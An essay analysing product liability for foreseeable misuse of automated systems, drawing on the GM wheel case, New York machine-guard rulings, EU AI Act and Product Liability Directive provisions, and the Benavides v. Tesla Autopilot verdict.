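In the early 1960s, General Motors fitted an optional wheel to about 200,000 pickup trucks, and some of the wheels broke. The US government wanted the company to notify owners of a defect. General Motors blamed the owners for overloading their trucks, often with heavy camper bodies.

In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (Leventhal, 1975), the appeals court ruled that a vehicle is defective if a significant number fail in normal operation. Normal operation includes "ordinary abuse", which the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but not "gross abuse", which it couldn't. For example, collapsing under four times its specified load wouldn't make a wheel defective if that was also twice the load anyone could realistically expect. The court rejected the government's argument that a large number of failures was enough, whatever the cause,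 and General Motors' argument that only failures within its stated weight limits should count.

The manufacturer has to prove that the abuse was unforeseeable. General Motors got the chance to prove this because the government's evidence included some trucks that had carried far more than their limit.

Few people would blame a company for failing to prevent something no careful person would have predicted, but developers of assistive AI can rarely use this excuse. Bainbridge explained in 1983 why people stop watching reliable machines, and steering-wheel weights were on sale by 2018. A doll head in front of the camera may have surprised Tesla's engineers, but they already knew some drivers wanted to fool the monitor.

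### Misuse a developer should expect

General Motors could not convincingly claim that it hadn't expected overloading, because its own lawyer had told the government that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". Leventhal wrote that the law also protects drivers who ignore the manual, so a manufacturer has to leave some margin for them.

The court also held that the letters General Motors had sent to 280,000 truck owners about the danger of overloading couldn't replace the notice the law required. In those letters, the company blamed the way people used the wheels and didn't admit a defect.

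NHTSA (2016) applied the 1975 ruling to automated driving in an enforcement bulletin. The agency wrote that a system that lets drivers give up control may pose an unreasonable risk if it doesn't account for distracted drivers who have to take it back. It also considers "predictable abuse" a possible defect, and expects manufacturers to keep looking for such risks after the sale. A small number of failures can establish a defect if the danger is serious.

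The bulletin doesn't have the force of law. Its examples concern distraction and error, so it's unclear whether deliberately fooling a monitor would count as ordinary abuse. The 1975 test supports counting it, because the test depends on whether the manufacturer could foresee the abuse, and a manufacturer can easily foresee that people will use an accessory sold openly. A manufacturer would reply that a car with a fake driver is no longer in normal operation.

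### EU duties to plan for misuse

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, even before anyone reports misuse, and to update the assessment with what they learn after launch. They must first try to remove or reduce each risk through design, as far as technically feasible. Protective measures and information for users come after that, so a paragraph in the manual isn't enough if a practical design change would have worked.

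Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, including under foreseeable misuse. They must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. The provider also has to help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and its tests show that busy recruiters nearly always accept the ranking. The company now knows of a foreseeable misuse. It could ask recruiters to record their own view of an applicant before they see the rank, which would probably work better than reminding them to think independently.

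Article 14 is about making oversight possible, but a recruiter can still ignore a well-designed oversight tool. Like Article 26, it won't apply to recruitment software until December 2027, and it doesn't cover most cars or coding agents.

The new Product Liability Directive is broader and treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless, so what the manufacturer knew matters less than in a negligence case.

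Courts will judge a product's safety partly by how people can reasonably be expected to use it. The directive's introductory text extends this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine user losing concentration. A driver whose mind wanders fits that description well, but one who sets up a doll head to fool the car's driver monitor and goes to sleep probably doesn't. A pedestrian he hit could still argue that the monitor was defective if it mistook the doll for a person.

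The manufacturer also remains responsible after the sale for as long as it controls the software. It can't avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if an update caused the defect, or if the manufacturer failed to supply a necessary safety update. The driver's share of the blame doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes an injured pedestrian, though the manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from the driver.

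Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it excludes data used for professional purposes. A business such as PocketOS couldn't use it to recover the cost of a deleted database.

### When the manufacturer knew: the New York machine guards

New York's courts have dealt with manufacturers who knew that customers were disabling a safeguard. Plastic Jewel Parts wanted to mould beads directly onto a nylon cord. Its moulding machine had a gate that kept hands away from the moulds, but the cord had to run through the machine continuously, so the company cut a hole about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window. In October 1971, Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old who had worked there for about three weeks, got his hand through the hole and the moulds closed on it.

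The manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, knew about the holes. Its representatives had seen them in earlier machines at the factory shortly before the sale, and the company had refused in a letter to change the gate. A jury gave it 40% of the liability. New York's highest court overturned the verdict in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (Cooke, 1980). Cooke wrote that the machine had been safe when it was sold, and that a manufacturer isn't responsible when someone else destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". He thought the opposite rule would make manufacturers liable for practically every injury involving their products.

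Fuchsberg, the only dissenting judge in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice*, thought the manufacturer's knowledge strengthened the case for liability. The machine was the fourth it had sold to Plastic Jewel, which had cut a hole in each of the first three. Controls that required both hands would have cost $200, and a different gate $400 to $500, on a $28,000 machine. He compared the sale to giving a loaded gun to a child.

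Fuchsberg had the better moral argument. Plastic Jewel couldn't make its beads with the gate intact, so Reed-Prentice sold the machine knowing that the customer couldn't do the job safely. A fix was available for less than 2% of the machine's price. Cooke's rule makes more sense for a manufacturer that can't reasonably find out what each buyer has done to its product after the sale.

The same court limited the rule 18 years later. Hobart had sold a meat grinder in or before 1961 with a guard riveted to it, and a grocery removed the guard about three decades later. In 1993, Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old in his first week at the job, lost a hand and part of his forearm when the grinder caught his hand. Bowbeer and Killoran (1999), in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, report that Hobart had learned that other buyers removed their guards, and that it had put warnings on new grinders from 1962.

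The court ruled in 1998 that a manufacturer can have a duty to warn even if Robinson protects it from a claim about the design. According to the extract published by vLex, the reasons for not requiring manufacturers to design against later alterations are weaker or absent for warnings. A label is much cheaper than a machine that nobody can tamper with. The court added that the duty can arise after the sale, if use of the product reveals a danger and the manufacturer learns of it.

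A federal appeals court then upheld the verdict against Hobart. It reasoned that a warning about an obvious danger can still be useful because it can also tell people about a safer way to do the job. Drivers can see that a road is steep, but they may not know about a flatter detour. Similarly, a warning about bypass mode is more useful to most programmers if it recommends a container, which lets them do the same work more safely, than if it only says the mode is dangerous.

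Killoran and Bowbeer, a lawyer for the manufacturer 3M, object that the court let the jury assume a label would have prevented the accident, although Liriano couldn't read English. This is a good objection, even if a colleague might have read the label and told him what it said. The jury also assigned only 5% of the blame to Hobart and 95% to the grocery. A second jury later assigned a third of the responsibility to Liriano himself.

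New York courts have since applied the duty to a manufacturer that had learned a customer intended to disable a machine's safety devices. In a decision published by FindLaw, the court allowed the claim to continue because the parties still disputed whether the manufacturer had warned adequately of the danger.

### When the safeguard itself is the problem

*Robinson* protects a manufacturer only if the original safeguard was well designed. *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (Abdus-Salaam, 2014) concerned a machine for digging post holes. Its plastic shield kept breaking, and the farmer who owned the machine eventually threw the shield away. In 2004, the machine caught the jacket of a 16-year-old girl and severed her arm. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to three companies and 30% to the farmer. The court upheld the companies' liability because the jury could reasonably find that the shield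 was badly designed.

The dissenting judge pointed out that a new shield cost $40 and took half an hour to fit. He also suspected that juries blame whoever can afford to pay.

A driver monitor that keeps flagging attentive drivers is somewhat like the farmer's shield. If drivers disable it because it works badly, the manufacturer can't so easily put all the blame on them. But the shield no longer protected anyone when the farmer removed it, whereas an irritating monitor still catches some inattention.

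Another exception, which applies more directly to coding agents, is that a manufacturer can't rely on Robinson if it purposefully made the product to "permit or encourage" use without a safety feature, according to a 2005 decision on the New York State Courts website. Bypass mode fits this description closely. A developer would struggle to call a setting it built an alteration by the customer. It wouldn't automatically be liable, though, because the injured person would still have to show that offering the setting was unreasonable, and the setting has good uses in a container.

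All these rulings apply New York law, and courts in some other states give manufacturers less protection against foreseeable alterations.

### A known pattern with a remedy at hand

Cooke judged the machine as it was when it was sold because the manufacturer lost control of it then. He wrote that a manufacturer needn't follow its product through every link in the chain of distribution to see what users do with it. Software has weakened this argument. Tesla reached nearly all the cars in its 2023 recall with an update, and Anthropic can see which permission mode a Claude Code session uses and change the default. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is closer to Reed-Prentice's position because it can't monitor or update the copies.

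Many developers also keep supplying the system after they learn of misuse. Suppose a company hears that a hospital is using its stroke triage software for diagnosis. If the company renews the subscription without raising the problem, it resembles Fuchsberg's seller more than a manufacturer that learns a machine it sold years ago is being misused.

A developer can warn or suspend a single careless user, but a pattern of carelessness across users is a reason to change the product. No fixed number of cases makes a pattern. Developers should change the product after fewer cases when the harm is severe and the change is easy to make.

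If the remedy doesn't work well enough, the developer may have to withdraw the feature. Suppose a driving feature saves ten lives a year when drivers supervise it and causes 30 deaths when they don't. An update that prevents half of those deaths still leaves 15, which is more than the number of lives saved. An update that prevents three quarters leaves seven or eight, so the feature is worth keeping by this measure. Even then, some of the dead may be pedestrians who got nothing from the feature, so the developer would have to keep looking for a better remedy.

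### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict on these questions concerns a distracted driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving about 100 miles home from his office in Boca Raton, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction on a two-lane county road in Key Largo and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. McGee had dropped his phone and was reaching for it.

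The car was travelling at about 62 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who was severely injured.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla knew drivers relied on Autopilot too much and let them use it off the motorways it was mainly meant for. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash in Florida, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to suitable conditions and find better ways to detect inattention. Both were possible in 2019, when General Motors' Super Cruise already worked only on mapped motorways and used a camera to watch the driver. McGee's Tesla relied on the steering wheel to detect inattention.

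Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* notes that the company also pointed to its owner's manual and on-screen messages, which told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. At trial, Tesla stressed that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control.

In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, which implies a total of about $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

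In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and on 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked it to rule for Tesla or order a new trial. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that, if the court does neither, they want the punitive damages cut to three times the compensation.

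The effect of such a cut depends on what the court counts as compensation. A limit of three times Tesla's own share would be about $128 million, which would save the company $72 million. If the court counts the full $129 million, the limit would be $387 million and the award would already be within it.

In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and stresses that the jury mostly blamed the driver. The second point is weaker than it sounds, because the jury's percentages divide responsibility for the crash, while punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved. A company can be reckless even if it caused only a third of the harm. Whether $200 million is a fair punishment is a separate, harder question.

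The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, with the July briefs as the latest step.

McGee took his eyes off the road to pick up a phone. This was a lapse, not a deliberate removal of supervision with a defeat device. The verdict shows that a jury may hold a manufacturer partly responsible for ordinary distraction if it believes the company knew of the risk and could have reduced it. It doesn't show how a jury would treat a case in which the driver had fitted a steering-wheel weight. Tesla could then argue, as Reed-Prentice did, that someone had deliberately defeated a working safeguard. But if Tesla had known from its records that thousands of such weights were in use and had done nothing, the case for punishing it might be stronger than in Benavides.

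### When customers follow a score automatically

Customers' behavior can also change a developer's legal position. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. When a lender refused a loan to someone with a poor score, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and the lender had made the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice disagreed, ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision under data protection law if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused applicants with poor scores. EU law forbids fully automated decisions with such serious effects unless an exception applies. When one does, the people affected can often ask for a human to intervene.

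The court was worried about a gap in the law. If the lender alone counted as making a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender to explain a score that the lender didn't understand, while the agency that understood the score could refuse to explain it.

This rule applies even if SCHUFA wasn't careless and didn't know what lenders were doing, and the case wasn't about compensation. The rule covers only personal data and decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. But the reasoning could extend to the company that ranks job applicants. If recruiters stop reviewing its rankings, the company may become responsible for the decisions without having changed its software. It can find out whether they have stopped only by measuring how often they depart from the ranking.

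### When the developer encourages the misuse

A warning loses force if the developer's other messages contradict it. A metal plate on General Motors' trucks gave a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds, but the limit with the optional wheels was 5,500 to 6,700 pounds, depending on the tyres. An owner who trusted the plate could therefore overload the truck without being reckless, and Leventhal suggested that the government might use the plate to show that even substantial overloading was ordinary abuse.

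Tesla's product names raise the same problem. Many drivers in the IIHS survey took the name "Autopilot" to mean that they could let go of the wheel, although Tesla can point out that pilots also supervise an aircraft's autopilot. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that Tesla had used the name misleadingly in its marketing.

Elon Musk's statements may matter more than the product's name. As the Benavides trial began, Fortune (2025) reported that he was still publicly suggesting that Full Self-Driving lets cars drive themselves, although regulators had warned that such comments could make drivers rely on it too much. Drivers who have heard the chief executive say this may see the manual's warnings as mere legal caution.

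The message urging drowsy drivers to stay focused with Full Self-Driving is the most troubling example. Unlike a name or an advertisement, which reaches everyone, including people who will supervise carefully, this message goes to a driver whom the software has judged drowsy. Tesla could easily advise that driver to stop and rest instead. If a driver crashed after seeing the message, the car's records could show that it had detected the danger and recommended the wrong response.

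Developers of coding agents have sent mixed signals too. The command that starts Claude Code in bypass mode contains the word "dangerously", which warns users of the risk. But Anthropic also publicises a customer whose agent worked until 5 a.m., and people who see overnight runs as normal may start them in whichever mode interrupts least.

Encouragement from the developer doesn't excuse a driver who knows the rule and sleeps anyway, but it makes it harder for the developer to describe the misuse as the driver's independent choice. A company that profits from its customers' overconfidence has a duty to correct it.

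### Does liability deter useful products?

Supporters of Tesla's appeal fear that large awards will discourage innovation. NetChoice, a technology trade group, joined a brief arguing that the jury judged a 2019 car by later industry standards, and that such verdicts will make consumers less safe in the long term.

If Tesla spread the $243 million award over the two million cars in the 2023 recall, the cost would be about $120 per car, which is unlikely to stop anyone from selling driver assistance. But if each of the 13 fatal crashes that NHTSA linked to foreseeable misuse of Autopilot led to a similar award, the cost would be about $1,550 per car, and some manufacturers might drop the feature or charge much more for it.

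Heavy liability can deter a product that does more good than harm, because a manufacturer pays for the people its product injures but earns nothing from a pedestrian it saves. That would be a serious loss if the feature saves many lives, but the evidence that partial automation does so is still thin. The complaint about hindsight is fair in principle, but in 2019 a manufacturer could already restrict where its system worked and monitor the driver's face, as Super Cruise did.

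Liability can also be narrower than its critics suggest. A court can require a manufacturer to fix a known problem at a reasonable cost without requiring it to build a car that nobody can misuse.

### Adults who choose the risk

Another objection is that users are adults who know the rules. The user's choice to remove a safeguard is a good reason to make the user pay a large share of the loss, but it doesn't explain why a bystander should bear the part that the developer could have prevented. A programmer who turns off the prompts, ignores the advice about containers and loses her own files has little reason to blame the developer. But none of the people injured in these cases had chosen to remove a safeguard. Robinson, Liriano and the girl in Hoover were teenagers using or helping with machines that other people had altered, and Benavides and Angulo had nothing to do with the Tesla that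 struck the parked car.

Blaming the user can also protect a bad design. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator instead protects the system and the company behind it, by taking the blame as the nearest person even if they had little control over what happened.

Her idea fits people whose employers give them responsibility without the means to exercise it, such as an officer who has two minutes to check a long report. It may also fit Uber's safety driver in Arizona, who was convicted while the company faced no charges. It fits McGee less well, since he could have left his phone on the floor or pulled over. It hardly fits someone who buys a defeat device, because that person deserves blame for their own choice.

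When a user deliberately misuses a product, the company's design can look better than it is. If investigators find a weight on the steering wheel, they may stop asking why the car accepted it for an hour. The driver can be fully to blame for fitting the weight, and the manufacturer can also be to blame for ignoring earlier reports of the same device.

### The incentive not to look

If a developer's liability grows with its knowledge, the developer may be safer not knowing. Suppose a developer suspects that misuse will cause $30 million of harm, of which it would have to pay $10 million. Investigating and fixing the problem would cost $20 million. If it investigated and then did nothing, a court would add $50 million in punitive damages.

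| What the developer does | Cost if courts punish only actual knowledge | Cost if courts also punish deliberate ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look | $10 million | $60 million |
| Looks and fixes the problem | $20 million | $20 million |
| Looks and does nothing | $60 million | $60 million |

In the middle column, the cheapest choice for the developer is not to look, even though a $20 million fix would prevent $30 million of harm. Courts would remove this incentive if they treated a developer that chose not to look as if it had known. The figures are invented, but Axon's decision to have Draft One delete its original drafts suggests that developers do face this incentive.

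Negligence law already partly achieves this, because liability usually depends on what a company should have known as well as what it knew. But a court can't easily tell whether a developer avoided collecting data to escape liability or to protect its users' privacy, and both motives may be present. Liability without fault, as under the new EU directive, also helps, since a manufacturer of a defective product owes compensation whether or not it looked for defects.

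The EU directive also lets courts order a manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, and lets them presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. This doesn't help if the evidence never existed, so some record-keeping has to be compulsory. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically and their providers to monitor how the systems perform after sale.

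Developers that look for misuse also need some protection when they act on what they find. In US federal courts, an injured person generally can't use a later safety improvement as proof that the earlier product was defective. Without this rule, a manufacturer that updated its driver monitor after a crash would supply evidence against itself. The rule doesn't exclude earlier reports of misuse, so a company that received them and did nothing can still be held liable.
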